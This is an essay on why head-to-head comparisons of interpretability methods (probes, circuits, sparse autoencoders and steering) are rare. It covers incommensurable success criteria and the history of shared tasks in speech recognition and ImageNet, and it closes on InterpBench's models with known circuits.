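As of the end of 2026, comparisons of interpretability methods are not rare, but fair tests between approaches still seem to be. The evidence for this is a short list of known examples and the judgement of people in the field, rather than a count. The list is growing, as five of the six benchmarks in the table appeared in 2025 or 2026. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of probes and SAEs also belongs on the list.

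Orgad and colleagues write that many studies lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) describes steering evaluations as fragmented. AxBench, for instance, covers 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction-following. In November, Barez and colleagues wrote that interpretability still lacked widely accepted benchmarks. Existing tests mostly concern detecting a named concept, steering towards it, or finding something that researchers planted. None of the six compares how well all three approaches explain how a model reaches an answer.

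## Success criteria that cannot be converted into one another

SAEBench's eight scores have no agreed weighting, and different methods do better on each of CausalGym's two scores. One explanation for the shortage of head-to-head tests is that this problem extends beyond these benchmarks. Each approach has its own standard of success, and if nobody can convert one standard into another, a comparison between approaches may have no meaningful winner.

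### What incommensurability means

The term "incommensurable" comes from geometry, where it describes lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square, because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes how Kuhn applied the idea in 1962 to scientific traditions that disagree about which problems a theory must solve and what counts as a solution. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain what causes bodies to attract one another, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected of any mechanics. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped regarding the cause of attraction as a legitimate question.

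In his 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed five criteria that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who share them can still disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and they can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in one respect, since it needed one circle per planet rather than two to reproduce the rough pattern of the planets' motions, but calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much labour in either system. Even accuracy can favour different theories depending on what is being explained. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do.

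Two criteria for judging interpretability methods are incommensurable if there is no agreed rule for how much of one is worth how much of the other. Celsius and Fahrenheit are not incommensurable, because a formula converts one to the other. Incommensurable things can sometimes still be compared. The diagonal of a square is incommensurable with its side but plainly longer, and a method that does better on both criteria is still the better one. *Incommensurability* (Sankey, 2006) defines the term as incomparability or limited comparability, but Kuhn repeatedly denied that it implied incomparability.

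Some standards also determine which results count at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, accept only causal explanations as valid mechanistic explanations, which excludes ordinary probing results, however accurate the probe.

### What each approach counts as success

Probing researchers want a probe that predicts a property on examples it has not seen. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of finding something in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired their main task with a control task. The main task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on the control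 task only by memorising each word's label. As in CausalGym, selectivity is the score on the main task minus the score on the control task.

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so these two measures leave it unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

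Other researchers disputed the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must keep one label in the control task, so the task tests only memorization and is unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. Control tasks remain in use, but their results are not always reported in the same units. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports average selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263 for two models, based on how well the probes rank examples. CausalGym's selectivity is a difference in log odds, so its values cannot be compared directly with these.

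For circuits, the main criteria are causal. Barez and colleagues define them as ratios:

sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit replaced / performance of the whole model

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit replaced / performance of the whole model)

Researchers can test a circuit by replacing activations with reference values, such as activations from a corrupted prompt. Suppose the whole model's average logit difference is 3.5. If it falls to 2.8 when they replace everything outside the circuit, the circuit's sufficiency score is 0.8, the fraction of the difference that remains. If it falls to 0.7 when they replace the circuit instead, the necessity score is also 0.8, the fraction that is lost. The circuit must also be small, because the whole model would be perfectly sufficient for its own behaviour. Even for circuits alone, the MIB benchmark uses two metrics.

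SAE researchers look for accurate reconstruction with few active features. One common measure of reconstruction compares the model's prediction error, or loss, in three conditions:

loss recovered = (loss with rebuilt activations − loss with activations removed) / (original loss − loss with activations removed)

If a model's loss is 3 originally, 8 when the activations are removed and 3.5 when the SAE's rebuilt activations are used instead, the SAE recovers 90% of the increase in loss caused by the removal. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats completeness and sparsity as necessary for a good set of features but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the features.

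Steering succeeds when it changes the target behaviour and little else. Barez and colleagues call this specificity and measure it by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An average can hide differences between inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same steering intervention may work on some inputs and fail or cause unintended changes on others.

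### A model with two numbers

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how these criteria can conflict. Its activation has two numbers, (*u*, *v*), which equal (1, 1) when the input has some property and (−1, −1) when it does not. The two cases are equally common. The model gives the sign of *v* as its answer and uses the sign of *u* for a second task.

A probe given only *u* predicts the property with 100% accuracy. It would also pass a control task if many different words produce each of the two activations, because it could not use *u* to memorise a random label for each word. With two labels, its control accuracy would be about 50%. But flipping *u* from 1 to −1 never changes the answer.

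DiffMean subtracts (−1, −1) from (1, 1) and gets (2, 2). Scaled to length one, this is the direction (1, 1)/√2. To reverse the answer for an input with the property, a researcher can subtract α times this direction:

(1, 1) − α(1, 1)/√2 = (1 − α/√2, 1 − α/√2)

Once α exceeds √2 (about 1.41), both the answer and *u* flip, and the change in *u* spoils the second task. The circuit for the answer contains only *v*, and subtracting more than 1 from *v* alone flips the answer but leaves the second task intact.

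An SAE would favour the joint direction. If it used separate features for *u* and *v*, two would be active at a time, with a total activation of 2. If it used one feature for (1, 1)/√2 and another for its opposite, only one would be active, at √2. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Its features mix the part of the activation that drives the answer with the part that does not.

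| Criterion | *u* alone | *v* alone | (1, 1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sparse reconstruction | Needs further features for *v* | Needs further features for *u* | Rebuilds the activation with one active feature |
| Circuit for the answer | Neither necessary nor sufficient | Necessary and sufficient | Sufficient, but includes *u* needlessly |
| Steering the answer | No effect | Flips it; second task intact | Flips it; second task spoiled |
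| Specificity after a large enough change | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Probe accuracy does not distinguish the three candidates. The joint direction scores best on sparse reconstruction, and *v* scores best on the causal criteria. All three results are correct, because the property can be read from *u* even though *u* plays no part in the network's answer.

### The same gap in language models

Similar patterns occur in real networks. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, a probe was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but the causal effect was concentrated around the fifth. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show where to intervene. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, found that probes and contrastive vectors pointed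 in different directions but classified the type of failure about equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy on a three-way task.

Choosing SAE features by their resemblance to a probe can go wrong for the same reason. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started with a probe for truthfulness and looked for the SAE features behind the model's behaviour. Features chosen with the help of activation statistics flipped the behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the features that best matched the probe's direction. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents as SAE researchers, found that several agents could identify features that separated two sets of texts almost perfectly, but very few of those features steered the model reliably.

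However, a steering failure does not prove that the model ignores a direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined a model that never answered truthfully in one type of context, although a linear map recovered the truth perfectly from its activations. Steering along that direction at doses up to 8.6% of an activation's typical length produced no consistent response. In the two-number model, a dose below √2 does not change the answer either, even though the direction includes *v*.

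Some of the gap may also come from weak probes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested one direction in each of three models by removing it. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest direction had passed a test of statistical significance. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the result suggests that papers about probes and papers about steering often describe directions of unequal quality. The criteria may therefore agree more often than a comparison across papers implies.

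### The argument against contests

The incommensurability argument goes from these differences to a general conclusion:

1. The approaches make different kinds of claim. Probing concerns what activations contain, circuits concern what produces a behaviour, SAEs concern the units that make up activations, and steering concerns what changes the output.
2. No neutral criterion ranks these claims.
3. Therefore no contest between the approaches can settle anything.

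Critics of this argument can agree on a common goal, report several criteria side by side, or restate all the claims as causal quantities.

### A common goal

A shared goal weakens the second premise. If the aim is to reverse the two-number model's answer without harming its performance on the other task, *v* is the better choice, whichever approach it came from. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs, circuits and DiffMean vectors by different objectives even though all three can steer a model. The three can therefore be compared on how well they steer, whatever their inventors intended.

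But the winner depends on the goal, and AxBench's rankings for detection and steering differ. A good score on the chosen task may also not carry over to other conditions. If the test covered only the two-number model's answer, the joint direction would tie with *v*, and the damage to the second task would go unnoticed until somebody needed that task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to a "pragmatic" programme that judges interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. They argue that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify practical usefulness as one form of Kuhn's fruitfulness, so it does not address his other criteria.

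Researchers can find out which method is better for a common goal by testing the methods against it. Such a test can't determine which goal matters, but most comparisons don't require an answer to that question.

### Several scores without a total

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report results on all five of their dimensions, not just the favourable ones. Attribution faithfulness is whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions. Completeness is the share of the behaviour an explanation covers, and stability is how well a finding survives changes such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt. Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Human interpretability is whether people who see the explanation predict or repair the model's behaviour better than people who do not.

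Even if success criteria cannot be converted into one another, one method still beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When each method is better on different criteria, readers can apply their own priorities.

Researchers may not find a rule for combining the criteria that everyone should accept. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses an argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories. Okasha concluded that no procedure meeting certain reasonable conditions can always turn the criteria's separate rankings into one overall ranking. Suppose three criteria rank three methods as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three criteria rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so majority rule gives no winner.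 Numerical scores can avoid this problem, but only if people agree how much a gain on one criterion is worth on another, and they have no such agreement.

A more practical weakness of the proposal is that Barez and colleagues recommend different measurements for different methods under the same heading. For completeness, they suggest reconstruction for SAEs, recovery of the behaviour for circuits, and coverage of different concepts and distributions for probes. A table with a "completeness" column could therefore appear to compare methods when its entries measure different things. Causal validity comes closest to a shared measure, since researchers can test necessity and specificity for an SAE feature, a circuit or a probe direction. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not uniquely correct, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that measuring everything takes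 a lot of resources.

### Claims as causal quantities

Joshi and colleagues challenge the first premise. They want researchers to state precisely what quantity each claim is about, and to place it on a three-rung "ladder" devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. With *h* for an activation and *y* for an output, the rungs correspond to these questions:

- **Association:** does knowing *h* help predict *y*?
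- **Intervention:** does setting *h* to a new value change *y*?
- **Counterfactual:** for this particular prompt, would *y* have been different if *h* had been different?

In the two-number model, where "yes" means a positive answer, the difference between the lower rungs is simple to calculate:

P(yes | *u* = 1) = 1, but P(yes | do(*u* = 1)) = ½

P(yes | *v* = 1) = 1, and P(yes | do(*v* = 1)) = 1

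The "do" means that somebody sets *u* from outside. Observing that *u* is 1 reveals the answer, but if somebody sets it to 1, the odds of each answer are even, as usual. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until somebody brings a magnet.

On this scheme, ordinary probing results provide evidence about associations, as do SAE features that researchers have judged only by reconstruction and labels. Activation patching and steering provide evidence about interventions. The first premise is right that the approaches start with different kinds of claim, but researchers can also intervene on a probe direction or an SAE feature. They can then compare the effect with that of patching a circuit, provided that the prompts and the output measure are the same.

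Researchers' claims may already compete more than their methods do. Joshi and colleagues had a language model annotate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 99 of them, the wording could suggest evidence from a higher rung than the method provided, for instance when a probing paper says that a model "encodes" a property. The share falls from 53% to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excluded. These figures are rough, because Joshi and colleagues did not sample the papers formally and seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were. Still, if a probing paper implies that the model uses a property, an intervention could refute that claim.

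The proposal does not provide a universal score, because people still have to choose the intervention, the output and the prompts, and different choices can favour different methods. It also cannot establish every claim. Patching can show that a circuit is sufficient without ruling out another that would do as well, and Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain. How precisely researchers need to identify a model's internal variables depends on the task. Any of the three directions in the table is enough to classify the two-number model's inputs, but steering the answer without side effects requires separating *v* from *u*.

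### How much the argument explains

Approaches with different success criteria can still be tested against each other on some questions, such as which intervention changes a behaviour with the least damage. But without a common measure, they cannot be placed in a single ranking for interpretability as a whole. This also helps to explain why readers cannot assemble a comparison from published results, since one paper reports accuracy, another sparsity and a third the share of a behaviour recovered.

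The difficulty of converting between success criteria explains less well why tests between approaches are rarer than tests within them, because the same difficulty arises within each approach. Hewitt and Liang's two criteria favoured different layers of the same model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two mechanistic analyses of one algorithmic task that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. SAE researchers have no agreed way to weigh reconstruction against sparsity or usefulness, yet they still compare SAEs on SAEBench.

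## How shared tasks changed other parts of machine learning

Like SAE researchers, speech and vision researchers once compared methods without agreeing on what makes a good one. In the 1980s, speech researchers disagreed about whether a machine needed rules of language to transcribe speech. In the 2000s, most computer vision researchers doubted that neural networks could compete with systems designed by hand. Public contests did much to change minds in both fields.

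Shared tasks follow what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method. Organisers publish a set of examples with the right answers, such as recordings with their transcripts. Competitors enrol and use the examples to develop their systems. A referee then runs each system on new examples whose answers the competitors have not seen, and scores it by a rule fixed in advance.

A shared task of this kind meets most of the conditions for a head-to-head test, but it does not equalise the effort put into each method. Each method's own advocates tune it, so they cannot complain that a rival set it up badly. But a team may win because it has more people or faster computers.

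### Speech recognition

The shared-task method grew out of a funding crisis. *Fred Jelinek* (2010), Liberman's obituary of the IBM researcher who pioneered the method, recounts how John Pierce, a senior Bell Laboratories executive, halted most American work on machine translation and speech recognition in the 1960s. His committee's 1966 report persuaded the government to stop funding translation research. In a 1969 letter, he called each speech recognition project "an experience, not an experiment", complaining that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything from them.

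Other AI researchers kept their funding for longer, but their work was not evaluated much better. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave a few leading laboratories large grants with few conditions. Rival schools demonstrated their ideas on problems they chose themselves, such as puzzles or simulated worlds of toy blocks. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, and grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers relied on cues such as "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

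From 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM compared algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a score that a computer could calculate. DARPA adopted this approach in the mid-1980s. Koch and Peterson say Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed it in 1985, whereas Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme in 1986. According to Koch and Peterson, the team whose system transcribed the most words correctly from an unseen recording would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods.

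Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that relied on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model. This kind of model learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another, then chooses the most probable words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won clearly.

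The score showed which kind of system transcribed speech better, which DARPA wanted to know and years of argument between the two camps had not settled. The researchers knew the score was crude, since it counted a missing "the" as heavily as a missing "not". It also couldn't show whether people use rules to understand speech.

Many researchers disliked the tests, and some compared them to being back in kindergarten. They took part because money was scarce and DARPA was offering it. Newcomers also got a well-defined problem and the data they needed to work on it. Some groups joined without any funding, and researchers who had objected to two official tests a year began testing their own systems every hour. DARPA's managers could show their superiors a steadily falling error rate, and Liberman thinks this helped to keep the money coming for decades before there was a successful product.

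DARPA later funded shared tasks in machine translation, text retrieval and summarisation. IBM's researchers had trained statistical translation systems on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. In 1989 the company donated the records for others to use. Liberman stresses that speech recognition and translation became usable through a great many small improvements, without any major breakthrough.

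### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest using about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Each system could give up to five labels per test photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which none of the five was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports that they also tried a stricter measure that counted only the system's first choice, and a more lenient one that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only the five-label measure. In CausalGym, by contrast, whether DAS or the probe wins depends on which of two scores is used.

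Neural networks were out of fashion at the time. In Communications of the ACM, Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher, recalls a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at a leading conference. Malik was a sceptic himself. He told Geoffrey Hinton, a long-standing advocate of neural networks at the University of Toronto, that vision researchers would want to see results on the real-world datasets they used. Neural networks had done well on a small collection of handwritten digits, which vision researchers regarded as a toy dataset.

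In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, and scored an error rate of 16.4%. The other five teams used features designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture, and scored between 26.2% and 34.5%. Accounts of the contest often give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but that result used additional training photographs. On the same data, AlexNet beat second place by 9.8 percentage points. The previous year's winner had scored 25.8%, so hand-designed systems had stopped improving.

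| Year | Winner | Approach | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Neural network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Neural network | 2.25% |

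The field changed direction within a year. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used neural networks. The University of Oxford's team had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features. Two years later it came second with a neural network that had an error rate of 7.3%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). According to the same textbook, a trained person's error rate is about 5%, and the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017 because it had served its purpose.

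A single result did not persuade everyone immediately. Malik remembers researchers asking whether the success was fragile and whether it would extend to harder problems, such as locating objects in a picture. Both sceptics and supporters investigated, and within a year or two a modified version of the network led a separate benchmark for locating objects. The contest was so influential partly because sceptics like Malik had said beforehand what kind of evidence would change their minds.

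AlexNet also relied little on new theory. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to a network from 1989, but with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Its developers could train it because they had graphics processors and a large labelled dataset. Hand-designed features might well have won a similar contest ten years earlier, and that result would have reflected the computers of the time more than the potential of neural networks.

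### Why rankings survived heavy reuse

Machine learning researchers often posted test sets online with the answers and used them thousands of times, although a referee is supposed to keep the answers hidden so that competitors cannot tailor their systems to them. According to statistical theory, this reuse should have made the results worthless, which is why Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

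Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks rank models reliably. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. Rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, largely agree with those on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

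This is possible because a ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong. If reusing a test set inflates every model's accuracy by about five points, the order stays the same. The order can change if some models gain much more than others. Hardt thinks researchers avoided this problem mostly by luck.

Some results hint at similar stability in interpretability. SAEBench and CE-Bench give correlated results for SAEs, and the probe was the most selective method in nearly all the models that CausalGym tested. But the studies Hardt describes used new images for the same task, which was to name what an image showed. A ranking of methods by how well they detect concepts may therefore hold for new concepts without predicting which method steers best. In AxBench, the rankings for detection and steering differ.

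Hardt also explains why rankings have become less dependable for language models, and his reasons matter for interpretability benchmarks. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so one may have seen more material like the test than another. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the best ones. Many benchmarks now rely on language models as judges, which favour their own output. Statistical corrections can help, but when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

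### Testbeds that deflated claims

In speech and vision, contests showed which method performed best. In other areas of machine learning, researchers reran published methods under the same conditions and found that much of the apparent progress disappeared.

The case closest to interpretability concerns disentangled representations, which describe data with separate numbers for separate factors, such as an object's colour and its position. Several research groups had proposed ways to learn them without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six of these methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets whose true factors were known. It used six published measures of disentanglement and repeated each configuration with 50 random seeds. The random seed and the settings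 mattered more than the choice of method, so a lucky run of one method could beat an unlucky run of a supposedly better one. The researchers also could not identify the good models without labels. One of the main reasons for wanting disentangled representations was that later tasks would need fewer examples, but models that scored higher for disentanglement did not reliably show this benefit. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures did not always agree on what counted as disentangled.

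Locatello and colleagues also proved that the problem has no solution without assumptions about the data or the model. A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, *a* and *b*, each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

*c* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

Then *c* and *d* also have mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent of each other. They could generate any data that *a* and *b* could, equally well, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell which pair is the real one.

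SAE researchers face much the same task, but they can choose between the pairs by assuming sparsity. If usually only one of *a* and *b* is non-zero, then *c* and *d* are usually both non-zero, so researchers would choose *a* and *b*. The proof therefore does not rule out SAEs, but their success depends on whether the assumption is right for a language model. In the model with two numbers, for instance, assuming sparsity led to the direction that mixed the cause of the answer with something irrelevant.

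A second case is domain generalization, which means training a model on several kinds of data, such as photographs and cartoons, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built a testbed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing an algorithm's settings. The choice of rule matters because tuning on the supposedly unseen data uses information that the test is meant to withhold. The simplest algorithm, which pools all the training data and minimises the average error, matched the state of the art when carefully tuned. None of the specialised algorithms beat it by more than about one percentage point on average.

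Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, produced a similar surprise. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Once properly tuned, simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of those seven. The seventh clearly beat these methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

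In each of these studies, one team reran other people's methods and took as much care over the baselines as over the new methods, without needing enrolled competitors, a secret test set or a sponsor. A single team may tune an unfamiliar method badly, which is less of a risk when its inventors enter it themselves. But this design is far easier to organise than a contest, and interpretability researchers already use it. Kantamneni and colleagues did so in their study of SAE probes, where a stronger baseline again shrank an apparent advantage.

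### Whether interpretability meets the same conditions

Speech recognition and ImageNet had several advantages that interpretability has only in part.

The competitors agreed on what a speech recognition system should produce. BBN's statistical model and Carnegie Mellon's rules worked very differently, but both turned a recording into words. Some interpretability tasks also have a common output. Any method for detecting a concept can assign each text a score, and any steering method can produce altered text. But there is no standard output for explaining how a model reaches an answer.

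Shared tasks were easy to score because people had to transcribe each recording or label each photograph only once. A computer could then score any number of entries with almost no extra work. Detection methods can be scored the same way. Steering methods take more work to score, because each one produces new text that a person or another language model has to judge. A computer can score circuits, but it has to rerun the model for each one. Testing whether an explanation helps people requires new participants for each explanation.

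In these shared tasks, the referee had answers to withhold, since anyone who collects labelled texts for detection can keep some of them back. For a model's internal mechanism, there is usually no known answer unless researchers planted one. Having known answers matters more than keeping them secret, since Hardt's examples suggest that rankings can hold up even when the test set is public, but no referee can score an entry without knowing what is correct.

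Finally, a good score brought rewards. DARPA funded speech recognition directly. Later contests did not need such a sponsor because, as Koch and Peterson report, a leading benchmark result became almost a requirement for acceptance at major machine learning conferences. Interpretability researchers held a competition in 2025 for finding circuits and causal variables, but no major funder appears to have made grants depend on a contest between approaches.

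In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of modern data science to shared data, shared code and challenge problems, and notes that researchers most often leave out the challenge. They publish their data and scripts, so others can repeat the analysis, but nobody is trying to beat a score. Much of interpretability research fits this description. Researchers freely share models, sparse autoencoders and code, which makes it easy to check or extend a result but does not oblige anyone to compare it with a rival's.

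By these criteria, detection is ready for a shared task and steering is nearly ready. Work on explaining mechanisms lacks the standard output and known answers that a shared task needs, and money alone would not provide them.

### What concentrated evaluation costs

Koch and Peterson also argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a monoculture. They analysed about 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning grew sharply in 2013, while research on the alternatives stagnated. When a better score is the main proof of a contribution, a researcher's safest plan is to make a small improvement to the best existing system. The field then neglects qualities that the score doesn't measure, such as efficiency and explainability. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related article, adds that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced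 each other. Deep learning excelled at the accuracy that benchmarks rewarded, and because its models were hard to understand, researchers found it harder to judge them in any other way.

For about two decades after 1987, machine learning had both benchmarks and a wide variety of methods, including decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. No method had a decisive lead in accuracy, and reviewers also valued theory and economical use of data. The range of methods narrowed later, with cheap computing power, huge datasets and corporate money, so benchmarks alone may not explain it. Some of the narrowing may have been justified, since researchers have good reason to abandon methods that work less well.

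A few organisations can also gain influence by supplying the tests. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch describes a study of dataset use in about 130 research communities. Since 2015, these communities had concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets, and about 12 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. Koch stresses that the study did not measure whether this concentration had distorted the research. In interpretability, a popular set of SAEs or collection of concepts could give its creators similar influence over which questions others study.

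The most direct warning for interpretability comes from *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a dominant benchmark removes ideas whose value will only become clear later. In the late 1990s, support vector machines did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to them. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them. Neural machine translation also existed by 1997 but could not win benchmarks until computers, data and training methods had improved.

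Lotfi and colleagues think the risk is greater for interpretability than for image recognition. Whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is asking, but people have to decide what it means for a system to be interpretable. Researchers who optimise an early measure may therefore make rapid progress towards the wrong goal. This argument applies well to claims about understanding a whole model, but less well to narrower claims, because whether a detector recognises texts about the Golden Gate Bridge can be checked as readily as whether a photograph contains a bird.

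They also acknowledge that their historical evidence is limited, because all the neglected ideas they name eventually succeeded and nobody can count those that disappeared. They propose keeping benchmarks but having conferences judge papers under several scoring systems in parallel, so that a new idea could be accepted without a record score. An interpretability benchmark could similarly report separate rankings for detection, steering and discovery. That would recognize a method that is good at only one of them, but it would lose the single number that made the results of 1988 and 2012 so hard to dispute.

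## What an explanation can be checked against

Nobody can label the mechanism inside a language model the way people labelled the photographs in ImageNet, so researchers have two imperfect ways to test methods for finding mechanisms. They can build a model around a mechanism chosen in advance, but it may be so unlike ordinary models that success on it means little. Or they can use a model trained in the usual way, but then nobody knows which algorithm it learned.

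Researchers can run shared tests on either purpose-built or ordinary models, but a better score means less than it did on ImageNet. A method might score well on purpose-built models because they are unusually tidy, or on ordinary models because the score measures something other than whether the explanation is correct.

### Models built around a known mechanism

Tracr converts short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. For example, one program calculates, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far meet some condition. Tracr works out every weight from the program, without training, so researchers know what each part of the resulting model does.

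*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) explains that these models make poor test subjects because most of their weights and activations are zero, and they use only a small part of each activation for the task. Their features are also never in superposition, so a method could do well on these models without being able to separate the overlapping concepts that make real activations hard to read.

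InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr models, and the last is a simplified version of the GPT-2 small circuit for sentences about Mary and John. The training relies on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the reference model, whose mechanism is known, and the new network on the same input.
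2. In the reference model, replace the value at one step with its value for a second input. In the new network, do the same to the component assigned to that step.
3. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the reference model's.

Repeating this for many inputs makes each assigned component carry out its step, but other components may still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should calculate 3*x* + 2 using one of its three nodes. It can give the right output and pass every test on that node even if the other two nodes also contribute. Their stricter version of the training therefore also swaps the activations of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output.

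The weights of the resulting models look more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's do. Earlier tests had left unclear which of two circuit-finding methods was better, and the known circuits helped settle the question. ACDC tries removing connections one by one and keeps those that matter, while node-level subnetwork probing learns which components the model can do without. ACDC was clearly better on the InterpBench models (*p* ≈ 0.0004).

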